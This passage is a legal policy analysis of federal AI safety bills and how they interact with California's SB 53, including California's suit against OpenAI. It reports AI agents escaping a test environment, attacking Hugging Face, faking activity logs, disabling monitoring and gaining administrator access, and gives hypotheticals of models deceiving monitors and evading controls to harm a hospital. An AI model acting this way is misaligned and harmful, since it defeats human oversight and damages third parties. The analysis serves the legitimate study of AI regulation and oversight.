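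Cantwell led her party's negotiations against both 2025 attempts at preemption, but in *Cantwell signals openness to AI framework*, she said she was committed to developing "a federal standard that works". She seems to object to trading state laws for weak federal ones.

Anthropic had different objections. According to Newsquawk, the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put the agreement on hold. Anthropic opposed giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power and wanted the bill to require public disclosures about the risks from its systems. Such a requirement would have brought the bill closer to SB 53, and Anthropic's request for it suggests that the draft's disclosure rules were weak or missing. The summary doesn't give Anthropic's reasons for opposing the injunction power. The company had some cause for concern after Commerce's action against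 it in June, but if the power lapsed after a model's release, Commerce couldn't use it against dangers discovered later.

### Since the standstill

On 7 October, Cantwell published her own principles for AI legislation, but no bill text. Under her plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Systems would get closer review if they had dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls.

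Developers would also have to disclose risks publicly and report safety incidents, including unsafe self-improvement. These duties are closer to SB 53's than to anything reported about the Cruz–Klobuchar draft. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) says Cantwell had not decided how to enforce the rules but might include civil or criminal penalties. Her position had become considerably stricter since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill that relied on voluntary testing standards.

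Roll Call also reported that Cantwell was not involved in negotiating Thune's bill, although Reuters' sources had said in September that she had weighed in on it. Democrats won the Senate in November, which puts her in line to chair the Commerce Committee again in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said on 1 December that it was still unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take. Cruz does not appear to have scheduled the lame-duck markup he mentioned.

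## Bills that add federal rules or waivers without a broad override of state law

On 29 September 2026, with the Cruz–Klobuchar talks stalled, three Democratic senators asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill immediately. Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey wanted an AI Safety Board that would see new models before the public did. Cruz objected, which was enough to block the request.

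Three other Senate bills would change federal AI rules without broadly overriding state law. One would require developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing, another would let companies apply for waivers of federal rules, and the third would protect whistleblowers. If Congress passed any of these four bills, developers would almost certainly still have to comply with SB 53.

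### The AI Safety Board bill

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the bill's main terms. The board would be part of the Commerce Department and would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would have to implement safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

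Under this bill, the government would choose the safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to each company. The 45 days would also give officials time to test a model themselves. The published accounts don't mention penalties, a power to block a release, or how the bill identifies a frontier model.

Warner had introduced a separate bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061). According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, it would require developers to register frontier models and give the weights to the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days before release. Fines would start at $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in violation. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this process a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, because the NSA would only share guidance and the company would decide how to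 respond.

The July bill (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, very well at tasks that seriously endanger national security or public health. If the September bill uses the same definition, it could cover leading models that fall below SB 53's compute threshold.

By September Warner was asking for binding standards and more than twice as much time with each model. He still told the Senate that his request was "as pared down as possible", since it left out AI's effects on jobs and the question of who is liable for what AI agents do. He said he had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress could wait. Schatz asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense. The same day, the White House released its voluntary accord with AI executives. *Schatz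 Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz said in an interview that it shouldn't be up to the companies to regulate themselves.

Cruz said he shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a solution to the patchwork of state laws, and said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

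The complaint about haste is fair. The bill didn't yet have a number, and passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped committee work and amendments. But Cruz was negotiating his own bill in private, so he was poorly placed to complain about secrecy. His worry about authority is harder to assess without knowing how companies could appeal. Courts can normally review a federal agency's rules and orders, so they would have some role unless Congress ruled that out.

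Cruz's objection blocked the request without a vote, so the outcome does not show how much support the bill has. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to the issue in the lame-duck session, or sooner if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. The sponsors do not appear to have asked for a vote since.

None of the published accounts mentions an override of state law, and Cruz's complaint about the patchwork suggests that the bill doesn't contain one. The bill therefore probably belongs in this group, though a formally introduced version could still include a clause on state law.

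When a federal statute sets rules and doesn't mention state law, companies normally have to obey both. A developer could still argue that the statute displaced SB 53 by implication. In a 1983 case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety. The Court let California block new reactors only because the state had acted on economic grounds. If a court decided that the board occupied the field of frontier AI safety, SB 53 would be at risk of being displaced because its purpose is safety.

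That comparison is weak because nuclear technology began as a federal monopoly, and Congress later preserved state regulation for purposes "other than protection against radiation hazards". AI has no such history. Still, the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a one-sentence savings clause.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would direct the Secretary of Energy to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Choosing the Energy Department makes some sense because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and have experience with classified work.

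The department would have to start the program within 90 days of enactment. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would miss the same leading models as SB 53. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and give the department the materials it requested, such as code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy their systems until they had done so.

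The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system hides its actions from the people in charge of it. Some of the tests would be classified. The department would also have to look for serious threats to civil liberties and competition. These would be difficult to assess because they depend heavily on who uses a system and for what.

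A company that broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million per day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, so one that released a system and refused to take part for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The bill bans deployment only if the company fails to cooperate, and it sets no score that a system must reach. A company that had handed over everything could release a system even if the department concluded it was dangerous. Within a year, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, which could then decide whether to require a passing result. The department would also have to prepare options, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

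Hawley described the bill as "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Its response to a failed test would be modest, but its demand for model weights, a developer's most valuable secret, is less so. PYMNTS compared the bill to the European Union's AI Act because both impose their strictest rules on the riskiest systems, but the European law also regulates many ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

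The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter lists no later action. Cruz chairs that committee, so he can keep the bill from getting a vote there. Hawley still supports the idea, and called for mandatory pre-deployment testing in a Washington Post op-ed on the day Cruz blocked Warner's request.

The bill contains no preemption clause, and its duties would mostly add to SB 53's. California would still require developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports. Since SB 53 requires large developers to describe outside evaluators' role, they would probably have to mention the Energy Department's tests. They could redact classified results, because the state allows redactions for national security.

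### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz released the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. A regulatory sandbox is a program that lets companies try out products under relaxed rules, usually with some supervision. The bill would let individual companies get waivers from federal rules that hinder testing or selling an AI product. It would not impose general safety duties on developers.

A company would apply in roughly four steps:

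1. It identifies the federal rule and applies to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. As Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules* explains, it must describe the benefits of its system and how it will reduce risks to health, safety and consumers.
2. The application goes to the agency responsible for the rule. For children's online privacy, for example, that would be the Federal Trade Commission. The agency has 14 days to take up the request, according to Aggregoctt's *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, and can refuse it because of risks such as death, bodily harm or serious damage to health.
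3. If the agency does not respond within 90 days, the company gets the waiver automatically, The Verge Today's *Senator ted cruz ai sandbox bill* reports. A company can appeal a refusal to the White House office.
4. The company signs a written agreement that includes its responsibility for reducing risks. The waiver lasts two years, and the government can renew it for up to 10 years in total.

Cruz said in Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations* that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that developers should still face consequences if they cause harm. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House office, supported the approach, as did much of the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) linked the bill to a push by leading technology companies for minimal interference while they experiment.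 The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, warned that the administration could use waivers to "dole out favors" to large companies. Automatic approval strengthens that criticism, since an understaffed agency could lose the power to enforce a rule by missing a deadline.

The bill belongs in this group because its waivers apply only to federal regulations. A federal agency's decision not to enforce its own rule does not excuse anyone from following SB 53, which is a state statute. Roll Call reports that preventing "burdensome" state regulation was a separate goal in the framework Cruz published alongside the bill.

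A company might argue that a waiver reflects a federal decision to leave AI developers free, as federal airbag rules deliberately left carmakers free to choose. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), which involved the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on motorboats. The Court held that the family of a woman killed by a propeller could still sue the engine's manufacturer under state law, because a federal decision not to regulate does not by itself prevent states from doing so.

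The written agreement could cause a narrower problem for California, because a company could argue that it triggers SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts. But an agreement that only lifted a federal rule would not conflict with the state law.

At present, the SANDBOX Act would have little effect on frontier safety because there are few binding federal rules on the subject to waive. That could change if Congress also created an AI Safety Board. Depending on how Congress wrote the two laws, a company might get a waiver from the board's standards, which could leave SB 53 as the only binding safety law that still applied in full to its models. The Commerce Committee does not appear to have voted on the bill.

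### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a House version. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. The whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act closely resembles it.

The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report an "AI violation" or a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology. Congress Docket summarizes an AI violation as either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond to substantial dangers that AI poses to public safety, health or national security. The second part matters because Congress has passed few laws about frontier AI, so a developer could do something very dangerous without breaking any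 of them.

The federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, while SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves critical safety risks. If an engineer on a chatbot's billing team learned that managers had ignored evidence that the model can help users make a pathogen, California law might not protect the engineer. The federal bill would, because the managers failed to respond to a substantial danger.

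In other cases the employee would need California's law. A safety researcher might, for example, tell the state attorney general that the company has broken its published framework. Breaking the framework violates SB 53 but no federal law, so the federal bill might not protect the researcher unless the breach also involved a substantial danger. The anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates that SB 53 requires of large developers would also remain useful, since a ban on retaliation does not give employees a safe way to raise a problem internally.

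The remedies would overlap, so workers protected by both laws could presumably choose between them or use both, though no court would let them collect twice for the same lost wages. Like the Great American AI Act, the federal bill would let workers seek relief through the Labor Department and recover double back pay.

A federal whistleblower law doesn't usually displace state remedies. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant said the company had punished her for reporting radioactive contamination. A federal statute already protected nuclear whistleblowers, but a unanimous Supreme Court let her sue for emotional distress under state law as well. If state claims can survive even in a field the federal government regulates as heavily as nuclear safety, SB 53's whistleblower provisions should survive this bill.

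### One release under both laws

Suppose Congress has enacted the AI Safety Board bill and a large frontier developer plans to release a new model on 1 June. The model counts as a frontier model under both the bill and California's law. On 1 May, engineers discover that it has been deceiving the company's monitoring system in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The deception didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it, so it is a critical safety incident under California's law. It would probably also count as a safety incident under the federal bill.

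| When | SB 53 | AI Safety Board bill |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Have a safety plan and meet the board's standards |
| Every three months | Send Cal OES a summary of risks from internal use | No reported duty |
| By 17 April | No duty | Give the board access to the model |
| After the discovery on 1 May | Report to Cal OES by 16 May | Report by 31 May, or by 4 May if the threat to national security is imminent |
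| By 1 June | Publish a transparency report | No reported duty |

The federal and California requirements duplicate each other most clearly in the planning documents. The company could write a single document for both governments, as long as it covered California's ten subjects and met the board's standards. If the board required tighter security for model weights, the company could add that requirement to the framework, which would make it enforceable in California too.

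The incident reports also overlap. The board's ordinary deadline would be twice as long as California's, so Cal OES would have good reason not to accept the federal standard in place of its own. The company could avoid most of the extra work by sending one report to both agencies by the earlier deadline. It would still have to decide whether the incident qualified under each law. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California's 24-hour rule would also apply.

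The board's early access would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which gives no state official a right to test a model before release. Depending on how the bill defines a security incident, the federal incident rule could also cover events like the Hugging Face hack, which Cal OES did not consider reportable.

California's law would also fill gaps in the federal bill. The accounts of the bill mention no public transparency report, so without SB 53, customers and outside researchers might know very little of what the board knows about the model. SB 53's quarterly summaries could also alert officials to risks from internal use long before the 45-day period begins.

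Neither law clearly addresses changes to a model during the 45 days, though developers often keep training until shortly before release. If this company improved the model's coding ability in May, the board would have tested an earlier version than the one described in the transparency report. Restarting the 45 days after every change would delay even small safety fixes, but a company that never had to restart them could submit a weak version and release a much stronger one. Congress or the board would need to specify which changes were large enough to require new access.

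### The objection to double regulation

Technology companies and their allies have mostly complained about conflicting state laws. The White House has argued that a federal framework can succeed only if "applied uniformly across the United States", as quoted by Maui Now. Applied to these bills, that argument would mean that a federal safety law should replace California's, because otherwise developers have to pay lawyers and staff to satisfy two regulators on the same subject.

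Industry groups have also objected to some federal duties themselves. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, broadly supported a different federal bill, but its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told ArcaMax that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could endanger trade secrets. The same concern would apply to the Safety Board's access to unreleased models, and even more to the Energy Department's access to weights. Preempting SB 53 would not resolve this concern, because SB 53 does not require companies to hand over unreleased models or weights.

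Schatz came closest to giving a sponsor's reply when he introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Kim was among the cosponsors. According to Capitol Releases, Schatz said that Congress had a responsibility to get AI right, but that until it did so, states should not be punished for protecting the public. That leaves open what he would accept once Congress had acted.

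On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, and it warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

The case against double regulation is not very strong for SB 53 as it stands. The extra cost in the example is mostly for a second incident report and some legal work, a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California could still enforce its law if a federal administration lost interest in enforcing the board's rules.

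The objection would become more serious if California adopted the stricter rules that Newsom's experts recommended in November. A developer might then face two sets of substantive safety standards, and a test or security measure that satisfied one regulator might not satisfy the other. Congress could reduce this problem without displacing the state's law by letting the board accept California's tests and documents as proof of compliance when they meet the federal standard.

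## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the state powers outside SB 53

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. He relied on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to all kinds of businesses, not just AI companies. Most federal proposals to preempt state AI law would leave such general laws in place. California could therefore still bring a case like this one if SB 53 were preempted, although OpenAI would have some arguments for stopping it.

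### The hack and the investigation

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models, AI agents running on those models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of agents escaping. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to the state's figures in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions.

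The known damage was modest. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

Bonta already had some authority over OpenAI. In 2025 he approved the company's restructuring in return for a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reported the new investigation in early September. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. A coalition of state attorneys general also wrote to the company, saying it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according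 to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California's complaint accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by handing over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The total does not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, but the complaint describes several that sound serious. In one, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Other agents allegedly attacked foreign government databases containing health information.

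### What the state claims and wants

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. The deception claim is the more conventional part of the case. OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. The law requires the state to show that such assurances were likely to deceive people, but not that any customer relied on them.

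The nuisance claim is more ambitious. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, as when a factory fouls the air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves".

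California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. But that paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI can say the hack is over and it has since improved its safeguards. The state responds that the danger continues. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that it had found agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

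Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the total under the Unfair Competition Law depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe a combined $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, or $88 million if each of the 17,600 hostile actions were.

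Penalties for deceptive statements can add up faster. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was so high because the company had circulated so many misleading documents. Even so, an order specifying how OpenAI must test its models would probably matter more to the company than a fine.

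OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the hack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. According to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026), the company had promised in August to isolate its test environments further, tighten limits on internet access and increase monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

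If those steps work, they weaken the case for a court order, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public before July. Pusateri is right that other laboratories have had similar trouble, but that does not excuse a company from liability for its own statements.

### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

SB 53 is not one of the suit's stated grounds. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act against nuisances, and its introduction does not mention SB 53. The news reports on the suit, including *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), don't mention a claim under SB 53 either.

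SB 53 could still be part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute without listing that statute in the caption. The caption and introduction don't make clear whether Bonta does this with SB 53.

The state would have some basis for a claim under SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and not to mislead people about catastrophic risk, and a developer can break either rule without hurting anyone. The accusations in the complaint are similar. But the state would have to show that the monitoring promise was part of the framework SB 53 requires, or that the misleading assurances concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith. When a watchdog group accused it in February of breaking SB 53, the company told Fortune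 (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". A claim under the Unfair Competition Law avoids most of these arguments.

### Why the hack may not be a critical safety incident

Cal OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report the hack under SB 53. Bonta has not given this as his reason for using other laws, but SB 53 might have been little help to him because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The categories for compromised weights and loss of control require death or bodily injury, and the one for catastrophic harm requires far more damage than anyone has reported. The complaint alleges that agents gained high-level access to OpenAI's own systems, but even if they had reached a model's weights, there are no reports that anyone was hurt.

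The injury requirement was deliberate. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting every near miss, but it works poorly for cyberattacks. Victims of a hack usually lose data, money and time but are rarely injured directly, so an AI system could break into hundreds of companies without meeting the test for loss of control.

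The deception category does not require an injury, so it is the state's best option. The activity logs that agents reportedly faked in July might fit it. The monitoring problem OpenAI reported in October might fit better because the agents were in ordinary internal use, which the exception for tests does not cover. Still, an agent that switches off an alarm has not necessarily deceived anyone. The state would also have to prove that the behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and that the model was large enough to count as a frontier model.

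Even if the hack had qualified, SB 53 would only have required OpenAI to report it. The law does not prohibit a developer from losing control of a model or testing one in a poorly isolated environment, unless doing so violates the developer's own framework. Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models, and a penalty for failing to report would not do that.

### How the federal proposals would affect the suit

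The Great American AI Act would probably let this suit go ahead. The draft preempts state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and neither of the laws Bonta is suing under does that. Its savings clause also protects generally applicable laws and common-law remedies. California would need that protection because the separate one for rules on deployed models would help little with claims about tests done before release.

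Two parts of the case would be weaker. If Bonta used SB 53 to show that a practice was "unlawful", OpenAI could argue that the state was indirectly enforcing a preempted statute, and it would probably win on that point. The draft also forbids governments to use information CAISI receives from a company to regulate that company's activities. OpenAI might argue that this bars the state from relying on the company's federal incident reports. California could subpoena the same facts, but that can be slow, as it has been in this investigation.

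The FRONTIER Act protects generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, which should cover both claims. It bans state rules only on disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, so an order to build a more secure test environment falls outside the ban. An order to report every future loss of control to the state, or to hire an outside auditor, would be closer to what the bill prohibits. Bonta could reduce the risk of preemption by asking only for changes to the testing.

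The 2025 budget moratorium would have been a greater threat. It barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, and its exception arguably protected a general law only if that law's main purpose was to help AI. California could have replied that a law covering all businesses does not regulate AI models. It could also have noted that the moratorium covered models "entered into interstate commerce", which might not include an unreleased prototype. The later Blackburn–Cruz compromise expressly protected general laws on deceptive practices, but only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. OpenAI would have argued that an order about AI test environments fails that condition because it burdens only AI developers.

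The White House's March recommendations would bar states from regulating AI development but preserve general consumer protection law, though they are not statutory text. The Cruz–Klobuchar draft's text is not public, so nobody outside the talks can say whether its override would apply to this suit.

In November 2025, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general told Congress that states must be able to both use existing laws and develop new approaches to AI, according to the California Attorney General's *Cybercrime & Technology* (2026).

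### When a court order regulates AI development

OpenAI could object that the name of the law matters less than what the court orders. Suppose a judge in San Francisco required the company to isolate its test environments, monitor every agent continuously and keep certain models offline until they passed a safety check. A statute with those rules would plainly regulate AI development. OpenAI trains and tests its models for the whole country, so the order would affect much more than its California business. Attorneys general in other states could seek different orders, recreating the patchwork of state rules that Congress had tried to end.

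The Supreme Court has sometimes looked past labels in this way, as when it treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses. In 1995, it also held that the federal airline clause barred travelers from suing American Airlines under Illinois's general consumer fraud law for devaluing their frequent-flyer miles. The law covered all businesses, but the travelers would have used it to police an airline's prices and services.

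The wording mattered in that case because the clause displaced any state law "related to" those subjects. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Court considered a narrower clause, which barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that smokers could sue under Maine's deceptive practices law over claims about "light" cigarettes, because the suit rested on a general duty not to deceive. The phrase "specifically regulating" is closer to the cigarette clause than to the airline clause. If every order that affected AI development counted as a law specifically regulating it, the protection for general laws would also have little effect in suits against developers.

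OpenAI has made a broader version of this objection in another case. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff says the company argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. That is a weak reason to dismiss a claim of deception, which courts decide all the time, but a more persuasive reason for a judge to be cautious about designing test procedures for a technology that changes every few months.

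Federal regulations could strengthen the objection. Under the Great American AI Act, the Commerce Department could set rules for how developers assess and manage catastrophic risk. If the department deliberately let companies choose among several ways of containing their models, a state order requiring one of them might be preempted, despite the savings clause, for the same reason the airbag claim in *Geier* was. If the department issued no rule, the propeller-guard case suggests that the state order could stand.

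The state's claims therefore carry different risks. Penalties for misleading the public are the safest because they require OpenAI to be truthful without changing how it tests. The nuisance claim is the riskiest because it could lead to an order to redesign the tests. As a compromise, a judge could order OpenAI to do what it had publicly promised. In the frequent-flyer case, the Supreme Court let the travelers sue for breach of contract because they were only holding the airline to its own commitments.

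The same reasoning might protect the 2025 restructuring agreement. If OpenAI broke its security commitments, Bonta could argue that he was enforcing an agreement, not a state regulation. OpenAI would answer that it had little choice but to sign because it needed his approval. The agreement binds only OpenAI, so California couldn't use it against Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Claims about broken promises also depend on what companies have promised. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety commitments, and both House bills would create a similar federal requirement. If Congress blocked SB 53 without requiring anything similar, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, a cautious company could publish less about its testing, leaving the state fewer statements to challenge.

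## What each proposal would do to SB 53

The two House proposals would mostly move SB 53's duties into federal law. The AI Safety Board bill would add federal duties on top of California's. Nobody outside the talks can say what the Cruz–Klobuchar draft would do, because its text is not public.

The table gives the most likely reading of each proposal. The House readings are based on the June draft of the Great American AI Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and the Senate readings on press accounts from September 2026. "Displaced and replaced" means that federal law would block California's duty and impose a similar one, even if the federal duty started later.

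| SB 53 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Cruz–Klobuchar draft | AI Safety Board bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Displaced and replaced | Displaced and replaced | Unknown | Left in force |
| Transparency report | Displaced and replaced | Displaced and replaced | Unknown | Left in force |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Displaced without replacement | Displaced and replaced | Unknown | Left in force |
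| Incident reports | Displaced and replaced | Displaced and replaced | Unknown | Left in force |
| Whistleblower protection | Left in force | Left in force | Unknown | Left in force |
| State penalties | Displaced and replaced | Displaced and replaced | Unknown | Left in force |

The Great American AI Act would displace SB 53's requirements for three years, and the FRONTIER Act would displace them indefinitely. Under both, California's attorney general could seek federal penalties instead of state ones.

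### Cells that depend on disputed wording

The Great American AI Act's preemption clause exempts state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, and SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a model. California could argue that the report is a condition of offering a product to the public. That argument is reasonable for basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and restrictions on use, but weaker for the risk assessments, because the draft treats deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as part of development. A court might therefore let California require the basic facts but not the risk assessments. California would gain little from this, since the federal report would contain the same facts.

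Incident reports raise the same problem. If a released model causes harm, California could argue that its reporting rule concerns an event after deployment, but a model's escape during testing looks more like part of development. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test, so this argument would not have helped the state in that case.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft does not make clear whether internal use counts as deployment. If it counts, California could probably keep requiring the internal-use summaries. If not, the state would lose them, and reporting to CAISI would be voluntary.

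SB 53's whistleblower rules probably survive the Great American AI Act because they govern how a company treats its employees. A developer could argue that the rules apply only to frontier developers and mainly protect staff who manage risks during development. If the developer won, workers would still have the draft's own protection against retaliation, but they would lose SB 53's anonymous reporting channel and the notice of their rights. Future of Privacy Forum points out that California requires this notice and the draft does not. Even if the state rules survived, the protection for employees who report a breach of SB 53 would have little effect, because most of the duties a company could breach would be gone.

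The ambiguous word "new" in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause leaves some doubt about every duty the clause displaces. It is also unclear whether the clause displaces SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The House text bars state rules about *disclosing* how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and following a policy is different from disclosing it. California could therefore try to penalize a company that publishes a framework under federal law and then ignores it. The company would answer that writing, publishing and following a framework are parts of a single duty, which federal law now enforces. The text gives California a decent argument, but a judge might be reluctant to treat following a framework as a separate duty.

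The two House proposals also differ on whether California could lower its compute threshold to cover the leading models that now fall below it. The Great American AI Act would forbid this for three years because its preemption clause covers the development of "any artificial intelligence model". The FRONTIER Act might allow it, because its clauses on disclosure and audits refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from *frontier* models. A state could therefore arguably require frameworks for models trained with less compute. The state could not require incident reports for those models, because the clause on incident reports covers any AI model. The sponsors may not have intended either result.

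The Cruz–Klobuchar cells will stay unknown until the senators publish which risks their override would cover. The AI Safety Board column assumes that the sponsors add no override.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose all the relevant federal duties have taken effect, and a developer that counts as large under every definition lets a new frontier model manage its own servers. At 9 a.m. on 1 March, its engineers discover that a week earlier the model evaded their controls and disabled part of a hospital's network, injuring a patient. They have already shut the model down, so nobody is in immediate danger. The company tells no one until 15 April.

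- **SB 53:** The company had to tell Cal OES by 16 March. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty. If a court treats the missed report as one violation, the most the company could owe is $1 million.
- **Great American AI Act:** The company had to tell CAISI by 16 March. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in. Each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days of silence could cost $30 million.
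- **FRONTIER Act:** The company had to tell the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by 9 a.m. on 4 March, 72 hours after the discovery. The same officials could sue, and 42 days of silence could cost $42 million.
- **Cruz–Klobuchar draft:** The press accounts mention no duty to report incidents. If the override covered loss of control, the company might not have to tell anyone. Otherwise SB 53 would still apply.

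As written, both House proposals penalize a failure to disclose more severely than California does. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day, so California could try to count it as several violations, but the state would have to persuade a court.

The House proposals would also change how California learns about the incident. Its attorney general could opt in to receive the report from Commerce, but neither text sets a deadline for Commerce to send it. Cal OES, which coordinates the state's emergency response, would have to get the report from the attorney general.

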